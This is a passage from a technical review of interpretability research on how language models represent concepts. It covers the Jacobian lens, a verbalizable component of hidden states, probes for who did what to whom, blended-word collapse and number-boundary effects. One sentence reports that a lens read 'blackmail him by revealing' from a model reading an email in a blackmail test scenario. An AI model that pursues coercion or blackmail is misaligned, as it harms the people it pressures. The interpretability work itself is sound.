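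Deeper linear networks ended up with more parallel directions. The directions could become more parallel during training and then less so, and the size of the initial weights controlled the peak. In networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the score depended more on the inputs and less on the targets. Yang and colleagues also proved that, in very wide networks, directions are less parallel just after ReLU or one other common nonlinearity than just before it. They found signs of this in Gemma 4 and in DINOv3, an image model, where removing nonlinearities made directions more parallel and helped linear probes generalise. This supports one part of the theory in a large language model, but the formula for the end of training assumes linear layers, two concepts with two values each, and highly symmetric data.

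### Middle layers

Park and colleagues' theory applies only to the last layer, where an inner product with the unembedding vectors gives the exact effect of adding a vector on the logits. When a vector is added in a middle layer, later attention and feed-forward layers transform the result, so the same inner product no longer gives the effect. They say that their whitening method does not work for internal layers and leave the geometry there as an open question.

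*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) instead fits a linear map between internal layers, from the hidden state of a specific item, such as "Babe Ruth", at an earlier layer to that of its category, "baseball player", at a later one. This method also handles names of several tokens, which Park and colleagues' method can't. But the existence of such a map would not be evidence for or against right angles, because any invertible linear change of coordinates keeps the map linear and can turn right angles into acute ones.

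Zhang and McCoy have the most direct evidence from middle layers. They gave three large models prompts of the form "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the correct continuation is "actor". Replacing one hidden state with the corresponding state from a prompt about a linguist can change the answer to "linguist". They also fitted an encoder at every layer and built a replacement state from the difference between its filler-role representations of the two subjects. Across layers and token positions, the effects of the two kinds of replacement had a correlation of at least 0.999.

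So the part of the hidden state that the encoder assigns to the subject can change the model's answer as a full replacement does. But the two prompts in each pair differed only in the subject, so the experiment could not show whether the edit would leave a different verb or object intact, as claim 4 requires.

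## The part of a hidden state a model can put into words

Zhang and McCoy divided hidden states by fitting an encoder to labels they had chosen in advance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic divided them without such labels. They estimated which directions make a model more likely to produce each word, now or later, and then split hidden states into a part built from a few of these directions and a remainder. The remainder seems to include surface details such as the length of a line, but also tense and who did what to whom. The split therefore doesn't seem to match the one between surface detail and categorical content, even though categories such as "animal" and "Spanish" can be named in a word.

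### A direction for every token

Gurnee and colleagues call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The Jacobian here is a table in which each entry measures how much one number in the final layer's hidden state changes when one number in an earlier hidden state increases slightly. They computed these tables for 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, covering effects at the same token position and at all later ones. They then averaged the tables to get one matrix J for each layer.

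A token's J-lens direction at that layer is

direction = Jᵀ × u

where u is the token's unembedding vector. The inner product of this direction with a hidden state is roughly the score the token would get if J replaced all the later layers.

Suppose hidden states have two numbers and the later layers, on average, add twice the second number to the first. J then turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ + 2h₂, h₂). If the unembedding vector of "spider" is (1, 0), its J-lens direction is (1, 2), and the hidden state (0, 1) gives "spider" a score of 2. The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding vector without J, which gives a score of 0.

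Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the token "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the hidden state's "spider" and "ant" coordinates changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. In roughly the first third of the layers, the top-ranked tokens made little sense, and in the last few they were mostly guesses at the next token. The main results therefore concern the layers in between.

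### Splitting the hidden state

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its hidden states have dimensions, so the J-lens directions can span the whole space. If there were no limit on how many could be used, they could reproduce any hidden state exactly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow at most k directions, usually no more than 25, and only positive weights. An algorithm looks for the combination closest to the hidden state. That combination is the verbalizable component, and subtracting it from the hidden state gives the remainder.

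For example, let the direction for "spider" be (1, 0), the direction for "legs" (0, 1) and the hidden state (3, 1):

- With k = 1, the component is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1).
- With k = 2, the component is (3, 1) and there is no remainder.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary, and their experiments use different values. They stopped near 25 directions because, in the middle layers, that was typically the point at which another J-lens direction improved the match no more than a random direction would. At that limit, the component explained at most 10% of the variance in hidden states beyond what random directions explained.

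The possible components do not form a subspace. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its members, but with k = 1, (3, 0) and (0, 3) are possible components and their sum, (3, 3), is not. The choice of directions also depends on the hidden state, so a direction can contribute to the component in one sentence and to the remainder in another. The split therefore can't establish claim 3, that two properties have different fixed directions. It is more relevant to claim 4, which is about changing one property without disturbing the other.

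### A small component with large effects

Gurnee and colleagues obtained a vector for a concept by prompting the model with "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, recording the hidden state just before the model answered, and subtracting the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. With k set to 16, the verbalizable component accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

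They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item, such as soccer for rugby, using the J-lens directions of the two words, the verbalizable components of the two concept vectors, or the remainders of those vectors. A swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

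A second experiment used 90 two-hop questions. Like the spider question, each depends on an unstated intermediate step. To get a probe direction for each intermediate, the researchers averaged hidden states over prompts that implied it through different clues, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. With k at 25, the component made up about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. Here, a swap succeeded if the answer that fit the new intermediate became the most likely answer.

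| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions of the two words | 88% | 60% |
| Verbalizable components | 59% | 61% |
| Remainders | 5% | 28% |
| Remainders, with the J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers kept the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an unedited run, so that later layers could not rebuild the new concept there. This removed most of the remainder's effect. The remainder seems to have influenced the answers mainly by making later layers change the verbalizable component.

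The naming result follows partly from the method, since J-lens directions are defined as those that make the model more likely to say a word. The researchers also scaled all the swaps in that experiment to the same size, although a remainder with 93% of the variance is naturally almost four times as long as the J-lens component. But in a related test, the remainder had little effect even at several times the strength.

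The two-hop result is stronger because the swapped concept is not the answer. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the intermediate before it had worked out the answer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that swapping the country also swaps the capital because the directions for "France" and "Paris" are similar.

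Gurnee and colleagues compare the verbalizable component to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) discuss this comparison in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The commentary also includes an attempt to replicate the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

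Swapping J-lens directions had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. Tests with multilingual prompts and misspelled words worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimental error or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-hop questions, swapping the answer consistently worked better than swapping the intermediate, so the France–Paris explanation remains possible for Qwen. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, but still finds the evidence convincing that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory. Nanda regards the J-lens as a useful approximation to that memory, though it will miss some concepts and produce false positives.

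### Counting characters

The best evidence that a surface detail can stay outside the verbalizable component comes from text with line breaks. To continue it, a model must estimate how many characters fit on a line. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eleven passages and asked it to continue the text, state the line length, or give the first letter of that number when spelled out.

They also applied a swap that turned every J-lens count in the forties into the corresponding count in the sixties. For one passage, the results were:

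| Task | Positions with a number among the top three J-lens tokens | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 0 | Breaks the line in about the right place | Same place |
| State the line length | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give its first letter | More than 20 | F | S |

The other passages followed the same pattern. The count guided the line breaks even though almost no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the task required the model to name the count or use it in another step, numbers appeared and the swap changed the answer.

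The failed swap in the first row adds little evidence beyond the absence of numbers, because exchanging coordinates that are all close to zero changes almost nothing. The numbers may be absent because the model handles the count outside the verbalizable component, or because it represents the count verbally in a form that does not match the directions for number tokens. Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty when they swapped the subjects of simple factual prompts. At normal strength, the swap changed the top answer as intended in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. But in the line-length task, swapping number tokens worked when the model had to report the count. The count therefore had at least one form that the J-lens could detect, and the model seems not to have used that form for line breaks.

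Line length is a surface detail in all three tasks, but it enters the verbalizable component in only two of them. This supports dividing the hidden state by how information is used more than by what kind of information it is.

### Grammar and language outside the component

Categories can also be absent from the verbalizable component until a question requires them. In one test, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, Claude chose an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the top J-lens tokens. When Claude was asked for the next word's part of speech instead, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage.

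Another experiment tested whether an instruction could change the model's representation of a text outside the component. Gurnee and colleagues built linear probes for tense, part of speech, capitalization and programming language, and removed the 25 strongest J-lens directions from each probe's direction. Claude then read, for example, a present-tense sentence with an instruction to imagine it in the past tense. The instruction raised "past" by several standard deviations in the J-lens but moved the tense probe by at most about one standard deviation. An actual past-tense sentence moved the probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

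Information outside the component distinguishes past from present. It may not represent tense abstractly, because the probe could be detecting endings such as "-ed". A probe for part of speech is less likely to depend on one ending, but it could also be detecting word forms.

For eight passages, the name of the passage's language appeared in the J-lens whatever the task, but only some tasks depended on it. When "Spanish" was replaced with "French", Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. It still wrote Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

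The researchers made that swap only at the question tokens, so the passage's hidden states still identified it as Spanish. The model could have used either part of those states to continue the text. The experiment shows that writing in a language does not depend on the language's name at the question tokens, but it does not show that the model keeps a second representation of the language in the remainder.

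A broader ablation supports the same conclusion. At each token position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions, except those for words the model was about to say. Over the widest range of layers, this reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero, but hardly affected sentiment classification or judgements about whether a sentence is grammatical. The latter two tasks involve categories, and the model could apparently do them without the most active part of the verbalizable component.

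### Who treated whom

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested a category that is harder to confuse with wording, the roles of agent (whoever acts) and patient (whoever the action affects) in an event. The same two people can fill either role in sentences with almost the same words. A list of J-lens tokens such as "doctor", "lawyer" and "treat" does not show who treated whom, and Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether the verbalizable component holds more than such a list.

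Each set of test sentences combined two roles with two positions. After each sentence came the question "Who treated someone?" The last column gives the natural logarithm of the probability of "doctor" divided by that of "lawyer":

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds of "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | +8.37 |
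| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | −2.38 |

The model ranked the right answer first every time. The main experiment had 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger. It included active and passive sentences as well as other constructions, such as relative clauses.

The set mixes active and passive sentences, so position alone does not determine the role. A linear probe also cannot find the role by adding a cue for position to a cue for active or passive voice, so it can succeed only if the hidden state already combines the two.

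Dawlah and colleagues trained ridge-regression probes on the last token's hidden state, about three quarters of the way through the layers. They compared the full hidden state, a verbalizable component with k at 16, the remainder, and a random subspace with 16 dimensions. These are the accuracies in percent, with guessing at 50%:

| Input to the probe | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
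|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Remainder | 98.4 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Random subspace | 64.3 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| Verbalizable component | 58.7 | 57.3 | 57.4 |

Almost all the decodable information about role was in the remainder. The verbalizable component's size does not explain its low score, since a random 16-dimensional subspace contains on average only 16/5,120, or 0.3%, of the squared length of a Qwen hidden state. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the random subspace uses the same 16 directions for every sentence, while the J-lens directions can change between sentences, which may make the verbalizable component harder for a probe to use.

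Role is abstract, so these results rule out the simple view that the remainder contains only surface detail. They also fit Zhang and McCoy's filler-role account, because the component is a sum of directions for single words, which can lose information about which word fills which role.

### Testing on a new pair of people

The high scores come from tests on the same pairs of people as in training. When Dawlah and colleagues held out a whole pair, such as driver and passenger, accuracy at the last token fell to about 28% for the full hidden state and the remainder, and to 32% for the verbalizable component. Scores so far below 50% mean that the probes systematically reversed the roles for the new pair. They attribute this to the probing setup, because it happened with every input, but do not identify the exact cause. The 98% scores are therefore not evidence that the models have one direction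 for "agent" that works for any noun.

They found some transfer when they probed the hidden state at the person's own token instead. Across the three models, accuracy on a held-out pair was:

- 59% to 64% for the full hidden state
- 60% to 63% for the remainder
- 58% to 71% for the random subspace
- 51% to 52% for the verbalizable component

These scores are better than they look, because even a perfect probe could reach only 75% accuracy on active and passive sentences. The models read from left to right, so the hidden state after "The doctor" is the same whether the sentence continues with "treated the lawyer" or "was treated by the lawyer". When the doctor comes first, the probe can only guess. On Qwen, the random subspace scored 71% and the full hidden state 59%, even though the full state contains everything in the subspace. The probe on the full state had probably fitted details of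 the training pairs. There is therefore modest evidence for a general role direction outside the component and almost none for one inside it.

Dawlah and colleagues tried a more flexible probe that could multiply coordinates, which might be needed to recover a product of word and role, but it did not help. At the person's token, it scored 52% on Qwen's verbalizable component and 45% on Gemma-3-12B's. The component did contain some grammar, since the top J-lens tokens for Gemma-3-27B-IT included "noun" and "Passive", but knowing that a sentence is passive is not enough to tell who the agent is.

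### Removing the J-lens directions

Dawlah and colleagues also tested whether the models need the verbalizable component to assign roles. At one layer, they removed the hidden state's projection onto the ten J-lens directions chosen for each sentence. The model then answered one question about role and another about which person matched a professional description. If the directions matter specifically for role, the model's preference for the right answer should weaken more on the role question than on the description question. The loss below is the share of that preference lost on the role question minus the share lost on the description question.

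Removing the directions at the last token had almost no effect in any model. At the person's token, the results differed:

- In Qwen, accuracy on roles fell only from 79.0% to 76.8%, with a role-specific loss of 1.4 points.
- In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 74.0%. The role-specific loss was 27.5 points, compared with 0.6 for random directions.
- In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 73.6%, but the comparison is unreliable because the two questions were not equally difficult.

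The result for Gemma-3-27B-IT held for three versions of the lens. It is compatible with the failure to decode role from the component, because a model can depend on information that does not specify the role. When the doctor comes first, the model has to carry something about the doctor forward and assign the role later. Removing the J-lens directions could disrupt that process even if they never encoded "agent". Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only instruction-tuned model in the study and was also larger than the other Gemma, so the study can't show which difference matters.

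Dawlah and colleagues conclude that models compute roles outside the verbalizable component, although directions within it can steer some models' answers about roles. The steering evidence is weak. Pushing hidden states along a role direction changed the two Gemma models' answers, but it affected how they assigned roles no more than pushing along the direction for someone absent from the sentence. A separate check on the editing method also failed, because exchanging one person's J-lens coordinates for another's changed the relevant probability by less than half a percentage point in all three models.

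That failed check and the weak swaps in Nanda's replication on Qwen suggest that the J-lens may capture less of what these open models can put into words than of what Claude can. If so, the low probe scores may partly reflect a poor estimate of the component. The high scores on the remainder do not have this problem, but a better lens might move some of that information into the component.

### What the lens leaves out by design

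A concept whose name takes several tokens has no J-lens direction of its own. When a question depended on photosynthesis, the closest J-lens result was "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built directions for about 12,700 whole words by averaging hidden states from passages that led up to each word. These directions worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens became much less reliable as words got longer. So the remainder can contain concepts that a model can easily express in several tokens but not in one.

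Roles could be among the things a model can put into words. An experimental version of the J-lens produces short phrases. While a model read an email in a test scenario about blackmail, this version returned "blackmail him by revealing", but the standard J-lens could show the same idea only as the fragment "black". The phrase conveys a relation that a list of single words leaves out. Dawlah and colleagues used only single-token directions, so their results do not rule out a representation of role that the model could express in phrases.

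The averaging in the J-lens also favours some kinds of information. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength with which J transmits a direction is the product of three quantities:

strength = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

Here a is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer, ρ_τ measures how well its effects agree across later tokens, and ρ_c measures how well they agree across contexts. Both ρ_τ and ρ_c range from 0 to 1.

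Suppose a small push along one direction changes a number in the final layer by +1 at the next token, −1 at the token after that, and keeps alternating. The effect has an average size of 1, but the positive and negative changes cancel, so ρ_τ and the strength are both 0. A push along a second direction adds 0.3 at every token, so its strength is 0.3. The J-lens detects the second direction and misses the first, even though the first has a larger effect at every token.

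Ostrow and colleagues give syntax as an example of information that changes too quickly for the J-lens. By the same reasoning, the J-lens should also miss a running character count, which changes at every token, and perhaps the role of "doctor", whose effect on later words depends on what the text goes on to discuss. Such information may therefore be absent from the verbalizable component partly because of the averaging. Averaging can't fully explain the character-count result, because the J-lens did show numbers for the same passages when the model had to use them in an answer.

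The theory also shows why a component's share of the variance is a poor measure of its importance. Suppose hidden states vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another. If the later layers erase the variation along the first axis and double it along the second, the J-lens selects only the second, which has about 0.01% of the variance in the hidden states. The figure of 6% to 7% is therefore not evidence of a special compartment in the model, but the swaps are, especially those on two-hop questions.

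In four open language models, the leading J-lens directions scored higher than random directions on all three quantities. In small transformers trained on an artificial prediction task, directions mostly ranked in the order the theory predicted. But the theory applies only indirectly to the verbalizable component, because it describes the main directions of J as a whole, while the component is a sum of a few token directions.

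Ostrow and colleagues also propose a family of lenses for information that changes quickly. These lenses weight the effects at successive tokens by a wave of a chosen frequency, rather than taking a plain average. In the alternating example, weights that switch between +1 and −1 would make the effects add up instead of cancelling. The researchers have tried this only on the artificial task, so it is still unknown whether such a lens would detect tense or role in a full-sized language model.

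## Blended words and number boundaries: does graded detail become a category?

Most of the details discussed so far are all or nothing, since a token is either "robin" or it isn't, but others vary by degree. A researcher can feed a model a vector that is 60% one word and 40% another, and numbers run from small to large without a natural break. If a model sorted these inputs into a few categories, its hidden states might lose the exact degree. Experiments have found step-like responses to blended words in the middle layers and unusually large distances between numbers with different digit counts, but neither result establishes that the exact blend or number is lost.

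### Blends of two countries

A researcher can replace a token's embedding with a mixture of two embeddings. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues did this in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They filled the blank with

w × embedding of country A + (1 − w) × embedding of country B

They used 16 pairs of countries with single-token names and 40 sentences, and varied w from 0 to 1. At every layer, they measured how far the hidden state at the blank had moved along the straight line from the pure-B state to the pure-A state in the same sentence, as a fraction of the line's length. This fraction is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A by construction.

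In the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose roughly in proportion to w. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed near 0 until w reached a threshold, then jumped to nearly 1. The J-lens, which gives each token its own direction, begins to return meaningful words at about the same depth. The share does not depend on the J-lens, so it is further evidence that the model's processing changes there.

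The steepness developed over many layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much w had to change to move the share from 10% to 90%, which would be 0.8 if the share followed w exactly. This width dropped sharply between about 21% and 42% of the model's depth. It dropped a little earlier in the model for the part of the hidden state along the two countries' J-lens directions, but it also dropped for the part that remained after they removed the 16 strongest J-lens directions.

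They also chose the value of w for each pair at which the average over all sentences favoured neither country. In early layers, nearly every sentence gave a share close to 0.5. In the middle layers, the shares clustered near 0 and 1, so the same blend was close to one country in some sentences and close to the other in the rest. A steep curve with a slightly different threshold for each sentence would produce this pattern.

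The words at both ends of the line name countries, so the category is the same throughout. The hidden state comes to represent a particular country, but a word's identity is itself a surface detail. The experiment therefore shows a proportion being replaced by a particular word rather than by an abstract category.

An earlier study suggests that the size of the jump depends on what the two inputs imply about the text to come. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) blended the hidden states of two prompts after the first layer and measured how far the final hidden state moved. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt ending in "in" instead of "very", the final state barely changed near either end of the blend and jumped in between. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost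 linearly. These were illustrative examples from a small Qwen model, and the contrast was weaker in larger ones. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the change was close to linear in untrained models and became steeper with training and model size.

### Trained and untrained models

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, measured how much of the distortion comes from training. The test used 1,000 questions with a slot for a blended word, such as "In one word, is [slot] fast or slow?", with a blend of "rocket" and "turtle" in the slot. If h(w) is the hidden state for a blend with proportion w of the first word, the recovered weight is

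r(w) = (h(w) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

This is the same quantity as the share in the country experiment. Backour summarises it with a preservation score:

score = 1 − (average of |r(w) − w|) / Z

The constant Z scales the score so that it is 1 if r(w) always equals w, and 0 if r(w) switches from 0 to 1 at w = 0.5. With evenly spread weights, Z is 1/4, because the error of such a switch rises from 0 at the ends to 0.5 in the middle and so averages 1/4.

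For each model, Backour also tested five copies with the same architecture and random weights. These are the scores at different depths:

| Depth | Qwen3.5-4B, trained | Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | Gemma-4-E4B, trained | Gemma-4-E4B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Layer 1 | 0.820 | 0.696 | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| 12.5% | 0.678 | 0.837 | 0.651 | 0.854 |
| 25% | 0.507 | 0.873 | 0.385 | 0.860 |
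| 50% | 0.464 | 0.824 | 0.539 | 0.825 |
| 75% | 0.391 | 0.774 | 0.461 | 0.790 |
| Final layer | 0.332 | 0.732 | 0.475 | 0.765 |

At Qwen's final layer, the recovered weight was off by about 0.17 on average in the trained model and 0.07 in the untrained copies. The architecture therefore causes some distortion, and training adds more. In Gemma, the score was lowest a quarter of the way through the layers and then rose partway back, so a low score at one layer doesn't mean the proportion is missing from later ones.

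Larger models preserved the proportion less well. The final score fell from 0.632 in the Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.130 in the one with 27 billion. Scores for the untrained copies also fell, from 0.818 to 0.611, so larger size lowers the score even without training. But the gap between trained and untrained models grew from 0.19 to 0.48.

The score measures any departure from r(w) = w, whether or not it is a step. If r(w) were w², a smooth curve with no threshold, the average error would be 1/6 and the score 1/3, almost exactly Qwen3.5-4B's final score. Backour's plots show increasingly step-like curves in the trained models, and they are better evidence of a switch than the score is.

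### What a position on one line leaves out

Suppose that blends with weights of 0.6 and 0.7 end up at 0.95 and 0.97 on the line between the two words. On a plot, both look like the first word. But a probe that cuts the line at 0.96 can still tell them apart, provided that other influences, such as the rest of the sentence, don't move the positions much. If this noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the probe's error rate is Φ(−0.01/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column gives the error rate if the positions had stayed at 0.6 and 0.7:

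| Noise σ | Positions 0.95 and 0.97 | Positions 0.6 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 0.005 | 2.3% | Under 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 16% | Under 0.001% |
| 0.05 | 42% | 16% |

The steep curve makes the proportion harder to read, and the noise determines whether a probe can still read it. In the country experiment, the noise may be large because the threshold varies between sentences. If the sentence and the two words stay the same, the only noise is rounding. In smooth transformers like those covered by the injectivity theorem, the curve can't be perfectly flat over any range of weights, because it would then have to be flat everywhere.

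The hidden state can also keep the proportion in a direction that this measurement mostly ignores. Suppose it has two coordinates. The first is what remains of the blended embedding. The second is what the layers have added, which depends mainly on which word is in the majority:

| Weight w | Hidden state | Position on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.6 | (0.6, 2.97) | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | (0.7, 3) | 0.97 |
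| 1 | (1, 3) | 1 |

The line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so the position along it is (first + 3 × second) / 10. This position depends mostly on the second coordinate, so it looks like a switch. But the first coordinate is exactly w, and a linear probe can read it directly. If the noise that caused 16% errors on the line is equally strong in every direction, the best linear probe on both coordinates has an error rate of about 5%. The probe makes no errors if the surrounding sentence affects only the second coordinate.

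No published study appears to have trained a probe to recover the mixing weight from the full hidden state. Gurnee et al. and Backour measured positions on lines between two pure cases, along with J-lens readings or answer probabilities. We therefore don't know whether a linear probe could still recover the exact proportion from a middle layer.

Such a probe would need to be tested for transfer to new sentences. Testing it on new pairs of words takes more care, because it is arbitrary which country counts as A. One solution would be to train the probe to predict how much "France" a blend contains, using blends of France with some countries, and then test it on blends with others.

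### Why answers can't settle the question

Backour also asked models for the colour of a blend of three words, such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky". A faithful answer would give red a probability of 50%. Across six such triples and ten wordings of the question, the average probability for the largest component's colour was 99.5%.

A lopsided answer like this can arise even when the final hidden state preserves the proportions exactly, because the softmax exponentiates scores when it turns them into probabilities. Suppose one word gives log-odds of +8 for "red" over "green" and another gives −8. A 60–40 blend then has log-odds of 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 8 = 1.6, which makes "red" 83% likely. A 70–30 blend has log-odds of 3.2, which makes "red" 96% likely.

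This matters for Soft Thinking, a method in which a model reasons with blends instead of written tokens. At each step, the model weights the token embeddings by their probabilities and takes the resulting blend as its next input. If the log-odds in the example stayed the same, the 60–40 blend would become 83–17 after one step and 99.5–0.5 after two. Backour proves that in a balanced two-token version of this process, the majority token takes over if the log-odds are always beyond ±2. If they are always within ±2, all blends drift towards 50–50, so a 70–30 blend becomes indistinguishable from a 30–70 one. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the measured values were mostly above 2.

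Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested Soft Thinking by replacing single blends with their most probable token. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the resulting hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 to the originals. But most of the blends were almost pure. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, slightly less than that of a 95–5 blend of two tokens, so the replacement barely changed the input. We can infer little from this result about what happens to a 60–40 blend.

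Other experiments found that graded inputs can have graded effects on a model's answers. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) scaled down the weight that attention gave to four repetitions of "apple" and asked Llama 3 8B how many fruits the sentence mentioned. As they changed the weight, the favoured answer moved through 1, 2, 3 and 4, although the number of tokens stayed the same. They also report that models give a vector between two word embeddings a meaning distinct from both words. If so, the hidden state must contain something besides a position between the two words, and the recovered weight would not capture it.

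### Numbers on either side of 10 and 100

Numbers, unlike blended embeddings, occur in ordinary text. In psychology, categorical perception means that people can more easily tell apart two stimuli on opposite sides of a category boundary than two equally different stimuli on the same side. The standard example is speech sounds. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for a similar effect between numbers with different digit counts.

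The study compared two formulas for the distance between numbers x and y:

- Plain: |ln x − ln y|
- Boosted: |ln x − ln y|, plus 1 if x and y have different numbers of digits

The plain formula puts 9 at a distance of 0.11 from 10 and 0.81 from 4. The boosted formula adds 1 to the distance between 9 and 10, making it 1.11, but leaves the distance between 9 and 4 unchanged, so 9 is then closer to 4.

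Cacioli put the numbers from 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and averaged each number's hidden states over four sentences. The next step was to rank all pairs of numbers by the cosine distance between these averages, and correlate the ranking with that of each formula. The same procedure covered 13 numbers from 70 to 130. The table shows how much the boost improved the correlation, averaged over the main layers of the analysis. The last column shows whether a model could say where two-digit numbers begin:

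| Model | Gain around 10 | Gain around 100 | Extra token for an extra digit | Reports the boundary at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.063 | 0.279 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.035 | 0.162 | Yes | Roughly, at 11–12 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.060 | 0.268 | Yes | No |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | Yes | No |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.023 | 0.319 | No | No |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.032 | 0.305 | No | Not tested in the same way |

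The boosted formula fitted better at every main layer in all six models. Around 15, where the number of digits doesn't change, the plain formula fitted better. Around 150, an imaginary boundary improved the fit by at most 0.042. The effect is therefore specific to changes in digit count. The gains around 100 are larger partly because the plain formula fitted worse there, with a best correlation between 0.14 and 0.44, compared with 0.60 to 0.93 around 10.

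Cacioli concludes that a model's geometry can bend at a boundary even when the model can't report the category. The evidence that the models can't report it is weak. They had to choose between "one digit" and "two digits" as options A and B, and Mistral's answers depended mostly on the position of the options. Phi was at chance even when asked which of two numbers was larger, so its failure on digit counts may come from the question format. Llama and Mistral answered the question about size correctly at least 99.9% of the time, but that question can be answered without identifying how many digits a number has.

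### Tokenization

The tokenizer could produce the bend even if the model has no concept of "two-digit number". Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi use one more token for 10 than for 9. The extra token changes the positions that the hidden states come from and adds an input to attention. The token count does not change between 14 and 15.

Llama is the exception, because it has a single token for each of these numbers. Cacioli infers that the change in character count is enough, and that an extra token amplifies the effect. But Llama receives token numbers rather than characters (24 for 9 and 605 for 10), and these don't contain a digit count. It must have learned from its training text that 10 has something in common with 11 and 12, perhaps because writers use two-digit numbers in similar ways. The results around 100 don't support amplification either, since Llama's gains were larger than those of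 Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. Tokenization could therefore explain the bend in four of the models, but Llama's looks more like a learned category.

Cacioli used temperatures to test whether a verbal category alone could bend the geometry. Adding a boost at about 22°C to mark a boundary between cold and hot made the fit worse in all six models. This is only modest evidence that meaning has no effect, because the line between cold and hot is vague. The temperatures also ran from −20 to 100, so minus signs and changes in digit count could have obscured a bend at 22.

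Another control replaced the numbers with invented words such as "glorp". When a preamble listed the words in order, a boost at the corresponding place improved the fit by 0.004 to 0.017, which was less than for real numbers in every model. Without the preamble, the average gain was close to zero or negative.

Cacioli also trained a linear probe on Llama to tell numbers below 10 from the rest, and it was 100% accurate at all the main layers. That accuracy means little, because the training data were only 17 averaged hidden states, few enough for a linear probe to fit almost any labels. Cacioli ran a better test by adding the probe's direction to the hidden state while the model compared two numbers. At layer 5, this changed the model's confidence by 0.621, compared with 0.009 for random directions. At layer 16, it changed confidence by only 0.018, even though the bend was already well developed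 there. The direction affects the comparison mainly in early layers, but this doesn't show that the model uses it as a category of digit counts.

### Probes for magnitude and exact digits

Even if the distances between numbers show a bend, the model could still keep each number exactly, because a small coordinate could hold the value, as in the table of blends.

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) gives direct evidence about the embeddings of models that have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. Probes almost always recovered the exact integer from its embedding. The embeddings had wave-like patterns, and the paper disputes earlier findings that models encode numbers linearly.

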